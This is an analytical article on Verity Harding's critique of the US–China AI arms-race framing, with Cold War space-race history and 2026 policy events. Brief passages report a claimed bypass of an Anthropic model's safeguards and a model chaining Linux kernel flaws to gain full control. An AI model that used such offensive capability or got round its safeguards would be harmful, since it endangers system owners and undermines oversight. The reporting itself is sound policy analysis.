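# Verity Harding on US–China AI competition and the arms-race framing

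## Who is Verity Harding, and how did her view of the AI arms race develop?

Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist and the director of the AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at the University of Cambridge. She was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is a prominent critic of the idea that the United States and China are in an arms race over artificial intelligence.

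Harding regards competition between nations over AI as inevitable, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's news brief *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), but she objects to calling it an arms race. She argues that leaders who believe they are in an arms race will act on that belief and make the rivalry more dangerous than it had to be. She also holds that rivals can cooperate while competing. Her standard example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, during the Cold War, to make no national claims to outer space and to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

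### The basic terms

The arms-race framing presents AI development as a contest between the US and China that one side must win, modelled on the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. It usually assumes that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who works with Harding, thinks this is close to true of companies but misleading about countries. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), she describes the leading AI firms, which are American and Chinese, as fighting one another for market share. She groups AI itself with electricity and telecommunications as "general purpose technologies" that can drive growth across a whole economy.

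Middle powers are countries with real economic or technical weight that are not superpowers. Harding's examples are Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. Coyle's much broader definition covers every middle-income country and every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, apart from the US and China. The two definitions don't fit together well, because Harding's six have talent, minerals or huge markets to bargain with, and many countries in Coyle's group have much less.

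### From security policy to AI

Harding worked in government and security before moving into AI. She was a political adviser to Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister, with a focus on national security, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's profile, *Verity Harding*. She then became Google's head of security policy in Europe, where she worked on online extremism and encryption, among other subjects, according to the University of Cambridge's biography, *Verity Harding*. She has used this background to answer the suspicion that people who talk about cooperation do not understand threats.

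Harding's job at DeepMind, from 2016, was to explain AI to political leaders, including Barack Obama and Emmanuel Macron. She was also part of the OECD's network of AI experts in 2018 and 2019. The group drafted the first intergovernmental AI principles, which the G20 later adopted. In a WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), she recalled AI research in those years as "rooted in international cooperation". Over time, she began to notice that people she dealt with saw AI differently, as "a civilizational battle: the West versus China".

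She did her first Cambridge research on secondment from DeepMind, according to the Jesus College, Cambridge, profile *Verity Harding*. She therefore wrote her earliest text on the subject while employed by one of the competitors. Today she also runs Formation Advisory, a firm that advises chief executives on AI. This background doesn't refute anything she says, but it is relevant when she later blames the laboratories.

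### First statements, 2020 to 2023

In August 2020, in *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) proposed to spend a year comparing several earlier experiments in public policy. She and Coyle had held a workshop the year before to test whether the AI community could learn from such experiments. The cases included the Outer Space Treaty; Britain's Warnock Committee, which prepared the ground for the 1990 law on human embryology; ICANN, which administers internet domain names; and the European ban on genetically modified crops. She concluded early on that political leadership matters a great deal. Her examples of it were largely American: President Kennedy, whose moon programme spurred governments to make policy for space, and the Clinton administration, which looked for a framework to govern the early internet.

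Towards the end of the essay, Harding turned to AI geopolitics, complaining that the subject mostly added sensationalism to an over-hyped debate. She wrote that the usual story of an arms race between Washington and Beijing mostly left out other countries and international organisations. Her examples of what was missing were Japan, Africa, the European Union after Brexit, and closer ties between the UK, Canada and France. She called the arms-race picture "too reductive" and wrote that it would produce conclusions that were, "if not wrong, then deficient in their analysis".

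That is a fairly mild criticism, because a reductive picture can still be right about the main point. A reader who thought only two countries could build the most capable AI might have accepted Harding's whole list without changing their mind. In the same passage, she conceded that friction between Washington and Beijing would affect the industry, and she did not single out either government. Quartz's article *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* reported on her essay and added an episode she had not mentioned. In 2018, Canada and France led an attempt to create an international AI regulator with the backing of the G7, and the US stopped it.

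By November 2023 Harding was directing AIxGEO and her language had become stronger. In the University of Cambridge interview *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), she described a "creeping acceptance" that AI is a national security battle that somebody must win. She called the picture of AI as a precious resource to fight over "unhelpful, even dangerous", and said that it damaged scientific research, which depends on collaboration. Having faulted the framing in 2020 for leaving things out, she now faulted it for its effects and wanted to know where the narrative had come from and "who it serves". She thought that a UN treaty on AI was unlikely and that governments would do better to use the institutions they already had.

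ChatGPT came out between the two statements, in November 2022. Harding later told Khalili that its release, together with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, quickly turned the arms race into accepted wisdom. She had already complained in August 2020 that the idea dominated discussion, so ChatGPT probably did more to spread it than to start it. Aleksei Turobov, AIxGEO's research lead, traces it back further in *How geopolitical tensions are shaping the future of AI* (2024), to the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and to Xi Jinping's announcement that China would be an AI superpower by 2030. On that account, the idea took shape while Harding was at DeepMind, partly in response to what DeepMind had built.

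### *AI Needs You* and the early work of AIxGEO

Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) came out in March and kept the method of the 2020 essay and most of its cases. One chapter covers the space race between the US and the Soviet Union, and another covers in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the Warnock inquiry. Two cover the internet, one before and one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Genetically modified crops, which were in the original plan, have no chapter of their own. Library Journal's review names Kennedy, Mary Warnock and Al Gore among the central figures, so the book is again largely about what politicians and public servants did with a new technology.

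Harding wanted to replace the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, which her publisher's summary of *AI Needs You* calls the "dominant narrative". The summary presents the three histories as an alternative. Harding draws on them to argue that AI should be peaceful in intent, accept limits, serve a purpose other than profit, and rest on public trust. The choice of comparison matters a good deal to the argument about China, because someone who starts from the bomb will think first of stockpiles and deterrence, while someone who starts from IVF will think of ethics committees and legislation. But only the space race was a contest between hostile superpowers. The other two histories show that democracies can govern a new technology at home, and they don't address whether two rivals can restrain each other.

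In 2024 she also made her plainest concession. In *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, published by the British book trade's magazine, The Bookseller, she described the story that AI is an arms race somebody must win, and added, "There is some truth to that, and it's a big fight". She had made similar concessions before, allowing in 2020 that the rivalry would shape the industry and in 2023 that national security was important, and by 2026 she was calling competition inevitable. Quoting the plentiful evidence of fierce competition is therefore not enough to answer her, but she still has to explain how far the arms-race story is true.

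Meanwhile AIxGEO was becoming a research group. Turobov joined full time in the spring of 2024 and began to study how international organisations write about AI. That December, *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, proposed that states cooperate on AI domain by domain. They had analysed 714 policy documents from bodies including the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the project, says in *Global cooperation to make progress with AI* that they found broad agreement on regulation, innovation and implementation. Agreement in published policy papers is weak evidence of what a government will do when it has to give something up, but it gave the group a stronger basis for its argument than historical analogy. In presenting the report, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2024) suggested that countries with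 technical expertise and good diplomatic networks could act as "honest brokers".

### The 2026 anthology

On 13 January 2026 AIxGEO held a meeting at Jesus College, Cambridge, under the title "Reimagining the AI Arms Race", and prepared a short working edition of essays for it. The full collection followed on 29 June. Besides Harding, Turobov and Coyle, the contributors to Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, are:

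- Sir Lawrence Freedman, the historian of war
- Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister
- Baroness Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords
- Dame Wendy Hall and Kieron O'Hara, academics and authors
- Roy L. Austin Jr., who directs the AI initiative at Howard University's law school
- John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation
- Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the Paris AI summit

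Alex Krook of AIxGEO edited the book. None of the listed contributors writes from a Chinese institution, which is a gap in a book about rivalry between the US and China.

The contributors do not all share Harding's view. Bouverot and Tisné reject the language of a race altogether, while Harding accepts the idea of competition but objects to the military metaphor. Freedman looks at how domestic pressures, as much as geopolitical need, can lock states into competitions. Kono uses Japan's experience to warn that a middle power loses influence if it grows complacent about new technology. A finance minister could easily read that warning as a reason to compete harder.

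Harding makes her strongest version of the claim in her own essay. Computer Weekly, in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, quotes her calling the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy", a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. This charge no longer depends on the framing being inaccurate, but it needs evidence that the framing changes what governments do, which is harder to supply than a list of overlooked countries. It is also awkward for her, because if the framing has been making itself true since 2020, it is more accurate now than when she first called it reductive.

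### Middle powers and Washington

The countries Harding listed in 2020 as missing from the analysis have since become central to her argument. The 2024 report described capable nations as go-betweens. In the WIRED interview, conducted in early June 2026 and published on 8 July, she called for a coalition of middle powers, citing leverage and scale. She fears that countries which accept the two-sided picture will make themselves, as she told Khalili, "a small chess piece on one side or the other". She supports sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on, but thinks it unrealistic for every country to build all of it at home.

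She has also become more specific about whom she blames. In 2023 she blamed the "egos and priorities" of governments in general. In 2026 she attributed much of the tension to the US "taking a more isolationist approach", and she agreed that the major AI laboratories were complicit, because talk of an arms race gives them power. According to Khalili, in the two weeks before the interview President Trump had issued an executive order on AI full of nationalist language, and the administration had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, from the market. Khalili reports that Harding sees such rhetoric, and the administration's attempt to put export controls on American models, as signs that a worst-case scenario is taking shape.

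In 2020 Harding took her examples of leadership from the same country that, by 2026, had become her main example of what goes wrong. In the 2020 essay and the interviews of 2023 and 2026, she discusses how people in the West talk about China but says almost nothing about what China itself does.

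## Why does Harding think the arms-race framing does harm?

In the passages of her 2026 essay that Computer Weekly published, Harding writes that political leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race to an AI finish line will act accordingly. Since nobody knows where the line is, leaders can't tell how much effort would be enough, and the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Safety checks take time and shared research might help a rival, so a government that follows this rule has a reason to drop both.

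The prophecy comes true only if the rival reacts in the same way. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, use the security dilemma, an idea from international relations, to explain how that could happen. One state takes a step to protect itself, the other sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Each round of spending then looks like more proof that the race was real.

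In the BCG Henderson Institute's podcast *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, Harding said that if AI is an arms race, "anything goes in pursuit of winning". This helps explain why she accepts competition but objects to the military metaphor. Firms competing for customers still have to obey the law, but a country that fears defeat can excuse many harmful actions as necessary to win.

Harding applied the same argument to smaller countries when she warned Khalili that middle powers become chess pieces if they accept the two-sided picture. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how China reacts. But a country may also align with one side because it has no advanced chips or models of its own, and dropping the arms-race framing wouldn't provide them.

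### Does the framing change what governments do?

The best evidence for Harding's view is that President Trump gave the race with China as his reason for postponing a mild safety measure. On 21 May 2026 he was due to sign an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, quotes Trump's explanation that the US was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. The Washington Times (2026) reported his worry that the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead.

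A Pentagon memorandum signed by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026 also mentions "the AI arms race", in passing, in a sentence about system architecture. Singh, in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo treats the race as an established fact without arguing for it. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's view that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

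There is much less evidence about how China has reacted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect Harding's argument depends on, but it is only one person's remark. According to the same article, the Chinese government has other priorities. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. If so, the prophecy of an arms race has come true more in Washington than in Beijing.

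Beijing may also be reacting more to what the US does than to how Americans talk. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips, and any Chinese planner would have responded to that, whatever metaphor Americans used. Harding could answer that the framing helped produce the chip controls. Transformer's account gives her some support, since it traces the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

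Her critics have a stronger example in distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a better one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, documented what it called industrial-scale campaigns by three Chinese developers. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are its own, and it competes with the companies it accused.

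Part of Harding's argument still holds. She expects nations to compete, and a company that copies a better product is competing. But the arms-race framing doesn't explain the copying, since a developer short of chips would have the same motive without it. The episode also makes half of the rule she deplores, not helping others speed up, look like ordinary business caution.

### Is there a finish line?

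Harding says there is no point after which one nation can be said to have won at AI. Arbel and Tokson agree, mainly because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to do extra reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. On this view, a leader who speeds up often causes its competitors to speed up too.

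They acknowledge that some leads last. Leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which nobody can download. AI depends on those chips, so part of the American lead may also last.

The claim that the competition has no finish line is a weaker objection to the arms-race framing than it first appears. The nuclear build-up was an arms race, and it had no finish line either. Many people who want the US to compete harder are also seeking a lead rather than a final victory. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged policymakers to lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months. Even a temporary lead can matter a great deal, particularly in a crisis.

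AI that does AI research might create a true finish line. If each system could build a better successor, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the strongest argument against their view and give two reasons to doubt it. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and shortages of hardware and electricity would eventually slow progress. They conclude that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brought exponential returns. Exponential returns are exactly what people worry about, so the objection is still open.

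As a fallback, Harding writes that even if there were "some rubicon of AI dominance" to cross, isolationism and nationalism would not make AI safer or any nation stronger. She may well be right about safety. But a country with a decisive advantage would be stronger by definition, so her claim about strength denies the point in dispute, and she doesn't answer this objection in her argument.

Grace (2026) offers a better reply, which Harding doesn't rely on. *AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that going fast isn't clearly good for the racer, even on purely selfish grounds. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They write that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be "a race toward a brick wall", which would make coming first worthless.

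### Where the framing came from, and who gains

Harding told Khalili that two groups had pushed the arms-race idea. One sincerely believed that AI was dangerous, or would be in the wrong hands, and that democracies should therefore control it. The other opposed regulation and found China a useful "bogeyman". ChatGPT, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine then gave the idea a much bigger audience. She thinks the sudden rush of money into AI contributed to the change but doesn't fully explain it.

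Transformer's reporting supports much of this but gives a different chronology. It dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, so at least one major policy predates the shock Harding emphasises.

There is plenty of evidence for the second group:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.
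- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive used the same argument against state AI laws.
- OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

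Harding considers the laboratories complicit because they claim that AI is so new and powerful that only its makers can be trusted to manage it. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report of an early example, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

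Transformer has its own point of view. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with the outlet's editor and others. It also discloses that the outlet's main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded two of the research organisations it names as influences on Biden's China policy. However, the advertisements and testimony are on the public record, so readers can check them without relying on Transformer.

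A company can profit from a true warning. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Harding's account of who benefits from the arms-race story is a good reason to check the story carefully, but it can't show that the story is false.

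The lobbying record also complicates her argument. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that America stays ahead, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology abroad. Both companies appeal to winning but want opposite policies, so belief in a race can't by itself explain which policy a government chooses. And if opponents of regulation use China as a pretext, they would presumably find another if the race metaphor went out of fashion. The self-fulfilling prophecy best explains the behavior of people who sincerely believe in the race, since they might act differently if they changed their minds. To persuade them, Harding would have to address the danger they fear as well as the language they use to describe it.

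### Why she rejects the nuclear comparison

Harding told Khalili that people compared AI to the last arms race in living memory and began to talk about it as if it were a nuclear weapon. By his account, she thinks this risks preventing the international cooperation that would make AI safe and spread its benefits. Her own examples of what countries could work on together include food security and ending disease. Governments keep weapons secret and try to deny them to others, which is a poor way to handle a technology with such uses. She would rather governments looked to the space race as a model.

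Harding also said in 2024 that she did not expect AI to outsmart humanity and kill it. That fits her suspicion of laboratories that describe their products as uniquely powerful. If uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, Washington and Beijing would have the same reason to slow down, and neither could gain by cheating to get ahead. Someone who shares her view of extinction risk can't use that argument and has to base the case for restraint on smaller harms, which a determined government might decide to accept.

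Ferguson, by contrast, finds it "starkly obvious" that AI could be a weapon of mass destruction, and compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the US had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. He writes that the US would have such a model at least six months before China. He fears that Beijing might move first, most likely by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips.

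He concludes from this that the two governments need arms control soon. The Soviet Union put off talks on limiting weapons until it had caught up, but he argues that China should want them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb.

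Ferguson's paper is a counterexample to the idea that the nuclear comparison rules out cooperation, since he develops the comparison in full and ends up calling for a treaty. Harding could reasonably reply that the comparison still affects what kind of cooperation people imagine. Ferguson's scheme would create what looks a lot like the world she is trying to avoid, with two powers controlling advanced AI and Britain, India or Japan having about as much say over it as countries without the bomb have over nuclear arsenals.

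One of Ferguson's comparisons also supports her case. The world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors. These numbers show how far a technology's peaceful use can lag behind its military use. They don't prove that thinking of fission as a weapon caused the lag, since Ferguson blames the slow growth of nuclear power partly on overreaction to accidents. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of commissioned papers, includes other specialists who think traditional arms control fits AGI poorly and who propose new forms of governance.

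The capabilities of a model like Mythos are harder to reconcile with Harding's argument. Ferguson reports that it found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and linked them so that an attacker could go from ordinary user access to total control. Any defence ministry would want that ability and fear a rival having it.

Unlike a nuclear bomb, a model that finds flaws can also help to fix them, and Anthropic first gave Mythos to more than 50 large organisations for that purpose. The ability will also spread faster than nuclear weapons did, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. These differences count against treating AI as a whole like a nuclear weapon, but not against treating particular models as weapons. Harding's argument is little help to a government deciding how to handle such a model.

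### The American measures of June 2026

Harding told Khalili that the present course leads to excessive government control over AI, systems that are less safe and less useful, and "a lot of vassal states" that have to pick a superpower. Khalili brought up Trump's executive order and the withdrawal of an Anthropic model, and Harding agreed that they gave Europeans reason to worry about depending on American technology. Khalili dates the meeting to early June, but the withdrawal happened on 12 June, so at least that exchange must have come later.

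Trump signed the order on 2 June. Khalili's description of it as nationalist is fair, since the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises an "America First cybersecurity effort" and refers to "global AI dominance". But its instructions deal mostly with defending computer systems, and it never mentions China. It also sets up a scheme in which developers can give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order is weak evidence of excessive state control, because this scheme is voluntary and the text rules out any compulsory licence.

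The events of 12 June are far better evidence. That evening the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the US, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

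It is hard to say whether the arms-race framing caused this. The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely legal basis as a power to restrict exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used that power to keep chips from China. If it was the basis here, they applied a tool from the rivalry with China to an American product. But they may simply have feared misuse by criminals, and some observers suspected that they were targeting Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

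The directive also fits Harding's rule only in part. It stopped the US from helping anyone else to speed up, but it took the country's own leading models off the market, which a government determined never to slow down would not have done.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access had returned by the next day, a week before WIRED published the interview. Anthropic promised to give federal officials early access to future models. This gave the government a say over new releases within a month of an order that disclaimed any power to license them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the precedent could reach well beyond one or two developers if officials now regard AI models themselves as controlled technology.

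Harding's prediction about safety has some support from economic theory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of competitors, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The model is about companies, and countries may behave differently. It also fits poorly with the rest of her forecast, because she lists the centralisation of power among the harms, but in the model risk falls when there are fewer competitors.

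The June episode is most relevant to her fear of vassal states. The directive made no distinction between Chinese and Canadian citizens, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. When officials first relaxed the ban, they restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while customers in allied countries kept waiting. Those countries had lost access because they depended on an American supplier, and they would have lost it whether or not their leaders believed in an arms race.

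## What does she take from the Cold War space race, and does the history support it?

Harding prefers the space race to the nuclear build-up as a guide to AI because the space race produced an agreement while the two countries were still competing. The US and the Soviet Union competed in rockets, satellites and crewed flight from the late 1950s to the moon landing of 1969, and they signed the Outer Space Treaty two and a half years before the landing. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of her book, Harding says she is less interested in which country had the better satellites than in how the two managed to compromise under the threat of nuclear war.

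### A false alarm about missiles

Harding told the University of Cambridge that the space race was "born from a misleading Cold War narrative" about missiles. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets had also pulled far ahead in missiles that could reach the US. Politicians called this supposed lead the missile gap. By 1961, American officials knew that the US was ahead.

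John F. Kennedy helped spread the alarm while seeking the presidency. History Today quotes his warning that if the Soviets controlled space they could "control the earth". According to the magazine, he never believed that Soviet feats in space endangered the US, but he knew the subject could win him votes.

The missile gap is a good example of the self-fulfilling prophecy Harding describes. Kennedy's administration kept expanding the American missile force after it learned that the gap was imaginary, and the Soviet Union then built many more missiles. But the false story also came before the treaty she admires, so alarmist framing doesn't always stop rivals from cooperating.

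Harding credits President Eisenhower, as well as Kennedy, with leadership. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's government set up NASA in 1958 as a civilian agency and declared that American activities in space should be peaceful and benefit all mankind. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, finds that this idealism also suited the national security establishment. Sputnik had flown over many countries without any government objecting, which set a convenient precedent for American spy satellites. If space stayed peaceful, those satellites could watch the Soviet Union safely.

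### Kennedy's race and his offers to share it

In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union's Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project with dramatic results that the US could win. A moon landing suited him because it needed a much bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in rocketry would matter less. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit to a landing by the end of the decade. In NASA's published text of the speech, he warned that failing to try would leave the US last, then said that "this is not merely a race".

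Kennedy was blunter in private. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space." They were arguing about money. The JFK Library (2001), which released the tape, says Kennedy could have spread funds across the whole space programme but wanted to concentrate on the moon landing. The Christian Science Monitor's *JFK White House recordings* quotes him telling Webb that everything NASA did should be tied to "getting onto the moon ahead of the Russians".

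During the same years, Kennedy repeatedly invited the Soviet Union to cooperate in space. ZNetwork recounts that he suggested a joint expedition when he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, less than two weeks after his speech to Congress. Khrushchev seemed interested, then said that disarmament should come first. In March 1962, Kennedy wrote to him proposing smaller projects, such as a shared system of weather satellites, and offered to discuss bigger ones.

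On 18 September 1963 Kennedy complained to Webb about the cost of the moon programme. On a tape released by the JFK Library (2011), he says that without some military use it would "look like a stunt". Two days later he asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the moon should be "a matter of national competition" (JFK Library, *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1963). He may have wanted both peace and lower costs.

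The Soviet delegates seemed delighted, according to Smith's (1963) news agency report, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. But Khrushchev turned the joint mission down, fearing it would expose Soviet defence secrets. His son Sergei said in 1997 that Khrushchev had changed his mind by early November 1963, having decided he had more to learn from American technology than to lose. Little supports this account beyond Sergei's memory more than 30 years later, and Kennedy's death later that November ended the matter.

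Smith's report also mentions that Kennedy used the speech to accept a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft. The following month the General Assembly called on all countries to keep such weapons out of orbit, and the 1967 treaty made that rule binding. The ban lasted, so it fits Harding's argument better than the more ambitious joint moon mission, which never happened.

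### What the treaty covers

Johnson, by then president, proposed a treaty in May 1966, and both governments submitted drafts in June. Arthur Goldberg, the American negotiator, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on about 80 per cent of the treaty. According to Buono, they had taken much of the wording from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and from UN resolutions of 1961 and 1963. Representatives of the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 27 January 1967.

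| Subject | What the treaty requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National claims | No country may claim the moon, other celestial bodies or any part of space | Whether a country may own what it mines there |
| Nuclear weapons | None in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space | Ballistic missiles that pass through space on the way to a target |
| Military use | No bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres on the moon or other celestial bodies | Conventional weapons in orbit, and military satellites |
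| Astronauts | Countries must treat them as "envoys of mankind" and help them after an accident | The details of rescue, which a separate agreement covered in 1968 |
| Private companies | Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do | Any limit on how many satellites they launch |

The gaps in the Outer Space Treaty mattered immediately. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit and then drop a nuclear warhead. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, suggested that this didn't break the treaty because the missile never completed an orbit. India's delegation had called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous". *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) notes that the Soviet space station Salyut 3 test-fired a cannon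 in the 1970s. The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons didn't prevent this.

Harding herself listed gaps in the treaty in 2020, including the spread of private satellite companies, space debris, American plans for a Space Force and British preparations for "satellite wars". She added that the drafters had not expected the technology to become so cheap, and she thought the treaty would probably not last as a way of governing space.

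Harding was partly wrong about companies. She wrote that the treaty's drafters never anticipated that anyone but a state would have the resources to explore space. But Inside Science reports that the negotiators disagreed about private access. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the US wanted to protect firms that were planning communications satellites. They compromised by allowing companies into space and making governments responsible for them. But the negotiators did not foresee how powerful the companies would become.

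### Can self-interested rivals agree?

Harding's main lesson is that hostile governments can reach an agreement when it serves both of them. The Outer Space Treaty supports this, but each side had to give up little. Many critics complained that the negotiators had banned things neither country wanted to do, and the Chicago Tribune observed that no "wars of liberation" were brewing on Jupiter. Missiles on the ground and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 after General Earle Wheeler, the most senior American officer, testified that military work in space would probably double under it, partly because the US would need more satellites to check on Soviet compliance.

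Historians still disagree about what the treaty achieved. Buono cites Walter McDougall, who called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space peaceful, and Hal Brands, who thinks it helped create the conditions for later, more ambitious arms control. Buono himself regards the treaty as a real step towards disarmament that did little to slow the development of conventional space weapons.

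Harding's argument allows for the charge that the superpowers acted selfishly. In 2020 she urged policymakers to study what governments want and use those motives to encourage cooperation. But if the superpowers did act selfishly, the history supports a narrower claim than she sometimes makes. It shows that rivals will give up options they don't much want, whereas Washington and Beijing both want AI very much.

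### How much do leaders matter?

Harding's book keeps her 2020 emphasis on political leadership. In his review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, finds a strong "great man of history" strand in it. He points out that in her telling, the success of the space race depended on three exceptional presidents. This fits awkwardly with the book's call for ordinary citizens to shape AI.

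Buono gives much more credit to people below the presidents. Lawyers had been proposing rules for space since before Sputnik, and a UN committee spent years turning some of them into resolutions. Delegates from poorer countries also changed the treaty. Brazil argued for moving the promise that space activities would benefit all countries from the preamble to the first article, where it would have legal force, and it appears there in the final text.

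Some of these countries could host the satellite-tracking stations that the superpowers needed. In the summer of 1966 the talks stalled over these stations. The Soviet Union demanded that any country hosting one for another member of the treaty offer the same access to every member. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the US, objected. The Soviet Union dropped the demand that autumn in return for an American concession on how countries would inspect each other's moon bases.

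Harding could use this episode to answer Chesterman, and it would support her case for middle powers better than anything Kennedy did. Barentine and Venkatesan would disagree, since they write that developing nations were "wholly shut out" of making the treaty. Their claim is hard to accept given the specific amendments Buono records, although those countries failed to win the sweeping limits on military use that some of them wanted.

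If leadership is decisive, the lesson is also discouraging, because Harding's book says that the political will to lead for the world's benefit is missing today. Chesterman sees little hope of it in President Trump's second term. Asked by Khalili how far a technology's course depends on who happens to run the superpowers, Harding said "a huge amount".

### Is an early, incomplete treaty better than a late one?

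Harding calls the treaty's limited scope "a feature and not a flaw". The negotiators settled for what they could agree on, so a legal framework was in place before anyone walked on the moon. She thinks people working on AI should be equally willing to start with something imperfect.

Lawyers had argued in the 1950s about how early to write rules for space. Seven months before Sputnik, the US Navy's chief lawyer compared writing space law to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others cited the atomic bomb, which governments had failed to bring under international control in the 1940s, and feared that rules for space would also come too late. By early 1966 a Soviet probe had landed softly on the moon, and American officials wanted a treaty before astronauts arrived and governments were tempted to claim territory.

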